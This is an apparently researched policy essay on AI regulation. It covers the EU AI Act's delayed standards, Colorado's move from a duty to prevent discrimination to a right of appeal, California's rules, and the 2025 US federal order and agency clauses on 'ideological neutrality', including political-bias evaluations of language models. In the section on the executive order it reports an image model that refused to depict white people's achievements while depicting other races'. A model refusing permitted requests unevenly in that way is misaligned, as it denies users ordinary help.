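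The Commission's review is a more substantial safeguard. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the drafts and found problems, including requirements with the wrong level of detail. The Commission also rejected an existing international standard for AI management systems because it rested on a different idea of risk from the Act's. But reviewers compare standards with the law, and the law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The Commission also acknowledges that it has no power over a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. The European Parliament and national governments can formally object, but only after publication.

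Article 41 lets the Commission write its own requirements, called common specifications, if standards are late or inadequate. Developers that follow these specifications gain the same presumption as those that follow the standards. The Commission answers to the Parliament and adopts such rules under the scrutiny of national governments, so it has a better claim than JTC 21 to decide how much risk is acceptable. In February 2026 it had no plans to use this power, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards fell short and might issue guidance in the meantime.

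A public benchmarking institute could take over part of the work by maintaining test data and running the same tests on competing systems, so that authorities could compare one developer's error rates with those of the rest of the market. The Act already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. The institute would make it harder for companies to choose flattering tests, but someone would still have to decide which results are good enough to pass.

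The EESC, the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, insists in its opinion *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights. One way to respect that limit would be for JTC 21 to specify how to measure a gap between groups, and for the Commission to set the largest acceptable gap for particular uses, such as lending, through common specifications. Courts would still have to judge individual cases, and some rights, such as dignity, could not be measured as a gap between groups.

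### The 2026 delay

The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, before companies had standards to follow. The Digital Omnibus, the amendment that banned nudification apps, postponed them. Duties for the listed uses, such as hiring and lending, now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. The requirements on risk, data and human oversight for the listed uses did not change.

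The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes more cosmetic than real. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the EU has only gained time. People who want stricter rules could make the same complaint, because the amendment did not make the meaning of "acceptable" any clearer.

The standards bodies needed the time, as their most advanced standard, on quality management, failed its first vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. A further vote closed in June, according to the iTeh Standards catalogue, which lists the standard as not yet harmonised. The risk management draft was still open for comments in Germany until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). DIN sells copies of the draft from €173.40.

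The delay also affects which systems the law will cover. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design, though those meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A company that sells scoring software to banks in the autumn of 2027 may therefore never have to decide whether the software's remaining risk is acceptable, provided it makes no significant design changes.

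## Colorado's AI law: from a duty to prevent discrimination to a right of appeal

The EU lets developers set their own limit on how far software may disadvantage a group. Colorado's 2024 law would instead have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, with the attorney general and the courts deciding what counted as reasonable. The legislature repealed that duty in May 2026, before it applied to anyone. Under the replacement law, someone turned down with the help of software can find out why, correct wrong data and ask for human review.

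### Reasonable care

Senate Bill 24-205, the 2024 Act, covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential services. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" extended the definition to disparate impact, so a company could breach the duty without meaning to disadvantage anyone.

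Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to guard against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and write a yearly impact assessment for each system, covering its purpose, its data, the risks of discrimination and what they had done about those risks. Any company that found its system had discriminated had to tell the attorney general. A company that followed these procedures was presumed to have taken reasonable care, though the attorney general could rebut that presumption.

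A Denver bank's software might mark down applicants with irregular incomes, and refuse 30% of Hispanic applicants and 20% of everyone else. The Act set no maximum gap, but the bank would have had to notice this one and ask whether irregular income predicts missed payments. If average income over a year predicted them as well and the bank would have refused fewer Hispanic applicants by using it, a bank that knew this and changed nothing would have struggled to show reasonable care. If no alternative worked as well, the gap might have been lawful, because discrimination law often accepts a practice that a business can justify.

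The definition excluded companies' use of AI to test their own systems for discrimination, or to expand a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations. In a letter to legislators, he pointed out that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct but this one regulated results, and he urged them to reconsider it before it took effect. Legislators tried and failed to rewrite the Act substantially in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that August, when they agreed only to postpone its start from February to June 2026.

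### The lawsuit and two ideas of equality

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that parts of the Act violated the First Amendment, which protects speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). (EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, advocates for privacy and civil rights.) Later that month, the federal government, which was campaigning against state AI laws more widely, asked to join the case.

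The Justice Department (2026) argued that the equal protection clause barred Colorado from requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact by race or sex. It also argued that the clause barred the state from forbidding discrimination while exempting discrimination meant to advance diversity. The clause binds governments rather than private companies, so both arguments depend on the state having pushed companies to treat people differently by race or sex.

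The debate over the law reflects an old disagreement about what equality means. On one view, which legal scholars call anticlassification, an institution treats people fairly when it ignores their race and sex. On the other, often called antisubordination, fairness means not keeping a disadvantaged group in a subordinate position, and a rule that never mentions race can still keep it there.

American law recognizes discrimination by intent and by effect. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a power company had required a high school diploma and minimum test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at much higher rates than white workers, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled that they violated federal employment law regardless of the company's intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), however, it held that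 a gap between groups does not by itself violate the Constitution, so a ban on disparate impact has to come from legislation.

The two ideas conflicted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because no Black candidate had scored high enough for immediate promotion and the city feared a disparate impact claim. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well sued and won. The Court ruled that an employer can't discard results because of race unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. Justice Antonin Scalia added that the Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact law is compatible with equal protection. The Court hasn't decided that question, although in 2015 it allowed disparate impact claims under federal housing law and told judges to prefer race-neutral remedies.

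The strength of the department's first argument depends on what companies would have done to comply. The Denver bank could have lowered the pass mark for Hispanic applicants, which is plainly a racial classification. It could have replaced irregular income with a yearly average, which would apply to everybody in the same way. Or it could have built ten models of similar accuracy and picked the one with the smallest gap. This last option is harder to classify, because the software wouldn't use anyone's ethnicity, but the people choosing it would have looked at ethnicity to choose. The Act didn't require any particular one of these, so the department would have to argue that any duty to reduce a gap makes companies think about race. That objection would also apply to much of the discrimination law that courts have enforced since *Griggs*.

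There is also a good practical case for Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination. Software has no motives, so a law against intentional discrimination is hard to apply to a model that has learned to penalise a postcode. Removing race from the data doesn't help if the postcode carries the same information. A duty on the bank requires it to look for a pattern across thousands of refusals, which an applicant who sees only one refusal can't do.

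A Justice Department official also said that laws like Colorado's force AI models "to produce false results". A law can do this if it requires equal selection rates for groups with different shares of qualified people, because equalising the rates means misjudging more people, as the arithmetic behind New York's impact ratio shows. But the Act didn't require equal rates, and removing a factor that measures the wrong thing makes the results more accurate.

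The exception for diversity was harder to defend. The Justice Department described it as a carve-out for discriminatory algorithms. That overstates it, because the text concerned expanding a pool of applicants or customers, and a bank can advertise in Spanish without refusing anyone else a loan. Still, the exception covered efforts to increase diversity but not to reduce it, and the Supreme Court had become very sceptical of such one-sided rules by 2023, when it ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard. The legislature could have deleted the exception and kept the duty, but it removed both.

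### What the legislature kept

A senator introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May 2026, the Senate passed it by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and Governor Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Several of the revisions came from a working group that Polis had convened, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

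| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care | No new duty, but existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk programme and yearly impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Required | Dropped |
| Telling people that software is in use | Required | Required |
| Explaining a refusal | Required | Required within 30 days |
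| Correcting wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, to the extent commercially reasonable |

The 2024 Act already included a right of appeal, as the table shows, alongside the duty to prevent discrimination. The replacement law drops that duty and relies mainly on the right of appeal. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* calls the new law decidedly narrower and notes that the legislature left out the earlier Act's most controversial parts. EPIC regards several of those parts as important safety and testing requirements, and objects that many of the industries likely to use such software are exempt.

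The 2024 Act was about how groups fare, but the 2026 Act writes a different value into law: what a company owes an individual it has turned down. Suppose 100 Hispanic applicants ask the Denver bank for a review, and each time a reviewer opens one file, sees an irregular income and confirms that the software scored it correctly. Every review could be honest and careful, yet no reviewer would look at the gap between 30% and 20%.

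Someone could still sue the bank under existing discrimination law, and the new Act sets out how a court should divide the fault between developer and deployer. The Act creates no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. Developers must still give deployers documents on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, and both developers and deployers must keep records for three years.

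### The refusal letter

The Act required the attorney general to write rules on explanations and consumer rights by the start of 2027. A first draft came out on 11 August and a revised one on 6 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would require a lender to send each rejected applicant an individual explanation by letter within 30 days. The letter must describe the decision, what the software and any human contributed, and the principal reasons. Citing "internal standards or policies" would not be sufficient, but citing the applicant's credit score and length of employment would be. If a risk score was a principal reason, the letter must include the score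 and the data behind it. It must also identify any missing information that caused the refusal.

The most important clause may be the one under which a deployer breaks the rule if it can't explain how the software used someone's data or accurately give the main reasons for the outcome. A landlord using a model that nobody can interpret would therefore have a legal problem whenever it rejected an applicant. The draft lets companies withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so.

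People can also get the data and have errors corrected. If a company got a fact from someone else and has no documents to support it, the applicant only has to say that it is wrong. The company must then redo the decision with the corrected data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that applicants can't correct opinions, predictions or scores. For example, a tenant can have a mistaken eviction removed from her record but can't dispute her risk score itself.

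The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to much of this. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), it warned that applicants could use disclosed scores to work out how a model functions and then manipulate its results. The Chamber also wanted companies to name categories of data source, such as public records, instead of each broker and database. That would be cheaper for companies, but an applicant who learns only that an error came from "public records" doesn't know whom to ask for a correction.

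### When software "materially influences" a decision

The Act and all of these rights apply only if the software's output "materially influences" the decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome. New York's hiring law failed largely because employers decided for themselves whether it covered their tools.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposes a presumption that an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, is a material influence on a decision if it concerns the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it or used it to screen information, and it is consistent with the decision. The company could rebut this presumption with evidence. The department offered two versions and asked which it should adopt.

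Suppose a property manager reads the software's advice to reject a tenant, then spends twenty minutes phoning two former landlords, hears bad reports and rejects him. Under the first version, the test is whether the software's output was more than trifling. The manager could most easily escape the law by showing that she had recorded her own view before she saw the advice, but she hadn't done so. Under the second version, the test is whether the output was a substantial factor. She could escape the law by showing that she had reviewed substantial other information, that it supported the decision, and that she had the knowledge and authority to decide for herself. In the view of Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, companies would find the second version easier to satisfy.

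The second version can't show whether the software's advice influenced everything that came after. A manager who already expects a bad tenant may hear a lukewarm reference as a bad one. The software might then have decided the case even though she spent twenty minutes on the phone genuinely checking the reference.

The October draft used the second version, which the Chamber welcomed, but kept the presumption for cases where output and outcome agree. The Chamber had a decent objection to that. Crenshaw argued that the presumption confuses correlation with causation and penalises accuracy, because a trained reviewer working independently will often reach the same right answer as a good tool.

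Suppose the software and the manager are each correct for 90% of tenants and make their mistakes independently. They will agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, even if she never sees the software's output. A manager who simply follows the software will agree with it every time. If half of all managers are followers, learning that a manager's decision matched the output in one case raises the probability that she is a follower only from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.82) ≈ 55%.

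That is weak evidence about a single decision, but it doesn't make the presumption unreasonable, because the company knows how its manager worked and the tenant doesn't. A tenant who had to prove influence would nearly always lose because he wouldn't have the records. By the same arithmetic, a manager who judged independently would disagree with the software about 36 times in 200 decisions, while one who always followed it would never disagree. The rate of disagreement over many decisions is therefore a much better test than agreement in one, and the attorney general could ask for it.

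### The rules Colorado adopted

The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters. In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each one's AI score. The rules still presume that the score had a material influence, because the manager saw it while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut this presumption with evidence of the review. An employer can't rebut it if the manager simply picks whoever the software ranked first and considers no other information. Another factor in the adopted text is whether the decision-maker had "the time reasonably necessary" for an independent look.

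Neither side got what it wanted. In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that Colorado's definitions were broader than those in California, Connecticut and the EU's data protection law. At the October hearing, business groups from banking, technology and other industries objected to conflicts with existing laws and the short time to prepare (Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The Chamber asked for at least twelve more months. The department had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that such a statement isn't binding.

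On the other side, the advocacy groups EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026) had reminded the department in July that companies using such software remain subject to Colorado's other laws. By October they considered the draft a positive step but thought it had too many loopholes. Kara Williams, a lawyer for EPIC, testified that many of the rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility. The choice of the second version partly supports that complaint, because a company can now take its software outside the Act by documenting a human review before the decision. An applicant who is refused then has no right under the Act to a review afterward.

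As of 3 December the rules were not yet final. Staney reports that a court order in xAI's case had also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The repeal removed many of the provisions that xAI had challenged, so it is uncertain what the judge will have left to rule on. EPIC expected that some or all of the claims might be moot.

### Who reviews, and what they look at

Under the August draft, the reviewer must not, where feasible, have made the original decision or work under the person who did. She needs enough knowledge of the subject, training in accuracy and objectivity, and real authority to overturn the outcome. Senior managers may not steer her or retaliate against her, and she may not use automated decision software to help with the review. The company must acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish within 45, and where possible must suspend the refusal during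 the review. It must also keep a record of who reviewed the case, what evidence she had and why she decided as she did.

The scope of the review is less settled. Under the draft, a review is meaningful if it could change the outcome, and there are two kinds of review. In one example, a property company declines to renew a lease because of past violations, and the tenant shows that an investigation had cleared her. The reviewer must look at that evidence, since the software never had it. In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer only has to check that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the cut-off before confirming the refusal.

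The customer's "meaningful human review" therefore tells her only that the system worked as the shop had set it up. She could not challenge whether the cut-off was sensible. If the reviewer does find a technical fault, the company may repair the software and use it to make the decision again, even though that kind of tool may not assist in the review.

Companies can refuse a review that isn't commercially reasonable. The draft lists seven considerations for deciding this, including the harm to the applicant, whether it is reversible, the company's size and the cost. The company has to prove its case with specific evidence. If the refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, such as housing, the draft presumes that a review is reasonable. The Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* says these rules clarify when a review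 is "meaningful". The Chamber called them more prescriptive than the Act, which it reads as requiring only a trained person with power to override the decision.

### Does human review work?

Much of the research on human oversight is discouraging. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep their discretion, and some required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also found that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools and gives them someone to blame afterwards. He proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that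 oversight works for a particular tool before relying on it.

A later study tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that participants were equally likely to follow either system, and that their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews afterwards, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The fair system did lead to less gender bias, so the software's design mattered more than human oversight in this study.

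In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study of résumé screening, 528 people chose among equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 occupations. Working alone or with a neutral AI, they chose each group at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some shifted towards the recommendations even though they thought them poor. The participants weren't making real hires. A recruiter who has to work with the new employee might take more care, but might also have less time.

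These studies are about people who see the software's advice while making the decision, like the manager with the tenant's score on her screen. Review by such a person can take a tool outside Colorado's law, and the evidence casts doubt on that part of the rules. Knowledge, authority and access to other information are reasonable requirements. But the professionals in the European experiment had professional knowledge and were free to disagree, and they still followed discriminatory advice.

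A reviewer on appeal is in a better position because she comes to the case later, knows that someone disputes the answer, and has the applicant's reasons and documents. American health insurance offers some evidence about appeals, though not specifically about software. In 2023, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover many older Americans, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the ones appealed, according to the health research organisation KFF.

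Patients appealed 117 of every 1,000 refusals and won about 96 of those appeals. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among the other 883 refusals is probably well below the 82% success rate of appeals. But if only one in eight of them was wrong, that would be about 110 mistakes, more than the appeals corrected. Reviews can evidently change outcomes, but most people will still not use a right that depends on asking, and people with the least time, English or confidence will tend to be the least likely to ask.

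### California's narrower rules

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but human review can exempt a company from them, whereas in Colorado it is a remedy. The California rules cover software only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A company is exempt if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. Zweifel-Keegan calls this a relatively high bar for coverage, and the three conditions seem very similar to the evidence a company can use to rebut Colorado's presumption. The main difference is that Colorado assumes a score influenced the person who saw it unless the company shows otherwise.

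California also exempts smaller businesses. Its rules apply to companies that have more than about $28 million in yearly revenue, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits. It also covers insurance and public benefits, which California's rules leave out.

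For the decisions it does cover, California goes further in one respect. Companies must tell people about the software before using it, and must let them either opt out or appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. In Colorado, a job applicant has no right to refuse to be judged by software. California doesn't require an opt-out for some hiring and admissions tools that only assess people's ability to perform, if the tools work for that purpose and don't unlawfully discriminate. This last condition is a narrower form of the duty not to discriminate, which Colorado repealed as a general requirement.

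Early drafts of the California rules also covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance by supplying a key factor in it. That would have included the manager and her tenant score. Businesses objected strongly, and the state privacy agency cut that wording in 2025. CalMatters reported the agency's estimate that the cuts would reduce businesses' first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million, and that 90% of the companies covered by the earlier draft would no longer have to comply.

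The cost fell by 83% mainly because so many companies no longer had to do anything, and applicants to those companies lost the opt-out and the appeal. In October the Chamber asked Colorado to do its own cost analysis to help decide the timetable and final scope of the rules.

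## United States federal purchasing: political neutrality as a contract term

Colorado's law binds every company that uses software for certain decisions about people in the state. A government can also impose values as a customer, by refusing to buy products that don't reflect them. A president can do this without Congress by ordering agencies to put a term in their contracts. A company that dislikes the term can decline the sale. But many developers would rather maintain one model for all their customers, so a term written for government purchases can affect the model other customers use.

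President Trump used this power on 23 July 2025, when he signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The executive order applies to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It states that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market but has an obligation not to buy models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas".

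### Two principles and three incidents

The order requires agencies to buy only models developed according to two principles. Truth-seeking means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and indicating uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Ideological neutrality means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

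Trump justified the order with three incidents. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third said that nobody should "misgender" a person even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The pictures were inaccurate, and people who support diversity programmes could also object to the unequal refusals. The remark about the apocalypse was a bad moral judgement, which a rule about truthfulness doesn't obviously cover.

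The order's definition of DEI goes well beyond these incidents. It covers distorting facts about race or sex, but also the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that set out the evidence for and against systemic racism in mortgage lending would arguably incorporate the concept. DEI is also the only ideology the order names, so vendors have an example of forbidden left-wing bias but none of right-wing bias.

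The order lets vendors meet part of the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's ideological judgements, which they can do by sharing its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation), specifications or test results. A company that had told its model to prefer free-market solutions could publish that instruction, but it is unclear whether the model would still count as a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool.

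### What vendors must disclose

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into instructions for agencies on 11 December 2025. Under OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), an agency buying a language model must ask the vendor for:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, system or data, usually covering training, known risks and test scores
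- tutorials or other guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more information if the planned use calls for it, as a public chatbot may. It can request system prompts, details of what the model's filters block and the results of tests for political bias. It can also ask which training took place abroad and what the developer changed to comply with foreign regulations. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

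Every new contract for a language model must require compliance with the two principles, and agencies should add the requirement to existing contracts before extending them. OMB tells agencies to make these terms "material" to eligibility and payment, so that an agency can terminate the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. If an agency terminates a contract this way after giving the vendor reasonable time to fix the problem, the executive order requires the vendor to pay for removing its model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

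OMB did not set a minimum score for models. A vendor meets the minimum requirements by supplying a usage policy, a model summary, a tutorial and an inbox for complaints, and the agency then has to decide whether the model is neutral. Hickok (2026) criticised OMB in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying weak scrutiny to existing contracts. OMB kept the requirements light partly because the executive order had told it to allow for technical limitations and avoid over-prescription. Many vendors are also resellers that know little about how the developer trained the model.

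### How agencies rewrote neutrality in 2026

Without a test from OMB, agencies wrote their own versions of the principle. The table includes three from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that many other agencies buy through.

| Document | What neutrality means | How the government checks |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, July 2025 | No manipulation in favour of "dogmas such as DEI" | Left to OMB and agencies |
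| OMB, December 2025 | Same, without naming DEI | Vendor's documents |
| GSA's first draft, early 2026 | DEI named again | Secret government tests |
| Energy Department, May 2026 | No favouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default | Vendor's tests, repeated yearly |
| GSA's second draft, June 2026 | No manipulation in favour of dogma in general | Secret tests, revealed if used against a vendor |
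| GSA's final clause, autumn 2026 | Most of the wording dropped | Tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) has the most even-handed definition because it protects every viewpoint equally. Contractors must test for ideological and demographic bias, where feasible by comparing answers to prompts from opposing sides. If the department finds a serious breach, the contractor gets time to correct it. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or record the breach in the contractor's performance history. The clause sets no pass mark, and it does not yet cover the management contracts under which private operators run most of the department's laboratories.

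GSA's stricter first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), also barred a model from refusing government requests because of the developer's own discretionary policies. GSA later removed a requirement to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", according to EPIC (2026). The second draft let the government keep its tests secret unless the government cited biased AI as grounds for acting against a contractor, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*.

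Vendors and civil liberties groups both criticized the draft. A contractors' coalition wrote that companies that don't control a model "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). EPIC and three other groups warned that undefined principles and government-chosen tests would let an administration pressure developers to fit their models to its politics.

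GSA gave way on much of this. The final clause requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually and prioritise accuracy (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA removed the ban on partisan or ideological judgements and capped a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the affected order. The government can still run its own tests and suspend a model at any time. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement had been (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant.

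The term "unsolicited" may now matter more than the principles did. The old wording prohibited intentional bias, which a vendor could at least try to disprove. "Unsolicited" content could include a single unprompted sentence about racism or traditional families, and the vendor would have to guess which of them a tester would penalize.

The executive order remained in force after GSA's retreat. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, the Pentagon issued contract templates for enforcing both principles and told its buyers that compliance was mandatory, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Pentagon components can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase.

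### Testing for even-handedness

Developers had already begun to measure political bias. In one method, called paired prompts, a tester gives a model the same task from two opposing sides and compares the help it provides. For example, the tester might ask for an essay defending the Democrats' healthcare policy and then for one defending the Republicans'. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other does badly, regardless of which party it favors.

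Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and questions about evidence. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether both sides got equally good help, whether the answers acknowledged opposing views and whether the model refused. On equal help, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%.

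The small gaps between the top-scoring models mean little, because Anthropic ran its own models with their system prompts but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any, and it found that these prompts can noticeably change a model's even-handedness. When Anthropic checked its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against GPT-5, the two agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The two models could still make the same mistakes. They differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs of answers in which one sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

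An average score also does not show which side got the worse answers. If 94% means that 94 of every 100 pairs were even-handed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was uneven on about 81 of the 1,350 pairs. Conservatives might have got the worse answer in all 81 or in only 40. A buyer worried about partisan bias would care much more about this split than about the difference between 94% and 97%.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from an angry liberal version to an angry conservative one. GPT-5 graded each answer separately, rather than comparing pairs, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o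 scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Angry liberal questions led to more biased answers than angry conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed political bias. But most people aren't asking about politics. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones.

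The choice between the two methods can determine whether a model looks neutral. A model that enthusiastically agreed with every user would help both sides equally and could do well on Anthropic's main measure, but OpenAI's grader would penalise it for amplifying users' views. Both companies have since replaced the models they tested, but an agency requesting a bias test must still decide which kind of bias to test for.

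### Is neutrality possible?

Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral. People disagree about what neutrality is, and bias can enter through a model's training data, its design and its conversations with users.

Any test of neutrality needs a baseline, and choosing one takes a side. A test that puts neutrality halfway between the two American parties would treat whether the state should pay for everyone's healthcare as a contested question. In Britain, where the main parties all support a tax-funded health service, an answer that gave both sides equal weight would make a fringe dispute look evenly balanced. Refusing to answer isn't neutral either, because it leaves the user with whatever she already believed. Paired prompts also cover only two sides, so a libertarian or a socialist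 may find that neither prompt represents her.

Fisher and colleagues still think developers should pursue neutrality, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that it can be a matter of degree. They propose practical approximations, such as presenting several reasonable views or being open about a model's bias. This is a convincing reply to the argument that testing is pointless because perfect neutrality is impossible. For example, a model that writes campaign speeches for both parties is more neutral than one that writes them for only one, wherever the political centre lies.

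A contracting officer can compare how neutral two models are when choosing between them, but to terminate a contract she needs to know how much bias is too much. Anthropic acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition or measure.

### When truth and even-handedness conflict

The order's two principles can also conflict. For example, an agency might test a chatbot by asking what research supports the view that humans caused most of the global warming since the nineteenth century, and what research supports the view that natural causes did.

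An accurate chatbot will give very unequal answers if asked for evidence that human activity has warmed the planet and then for evidence that natural causes have. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that human activity had warmed the planet by about 1.07°C since the late nineteenth century, and that natural causes had changed its temperature by between −0.1°C and 0.1°C. The chatbot should give several lines of evidence for the first claim and say that there is very little for the second. But a grader that looks for similar depth and strength of evidence in both answers, as Anthropic's does, could mark the pair as biased. The developer could raise the score by padding the weak case or leaving evidence out of the strong one, and either would make the chatbot less truthful. A claim from the other side of politics, such as that nuclear power is deadlier than coal,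 would cause the same problem.

Equal treatment suits a question like whether to tax carbon, which depends on how people weigh jobs, costs and future generations. Someone therefore has to separate questions of fact from questions of value before testing starts, and many political arguments are about which questions are which. OpenAI counts one-sided coverage as a fault only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so its grader has to judge which viewpoints are legitimate. None of the five faults it tests for is factual error. GSA's final clause largely avoids the conflict between accuracy and neutrality by emphasising accuracy, but the government can test for truthfulness too, and officials may dispute the facts.

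### Four years of changing federal values

In October 2022, about three years before Trump's order, the Biden administration asked for something very different in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This non-binding document listed five protections: safe systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative.

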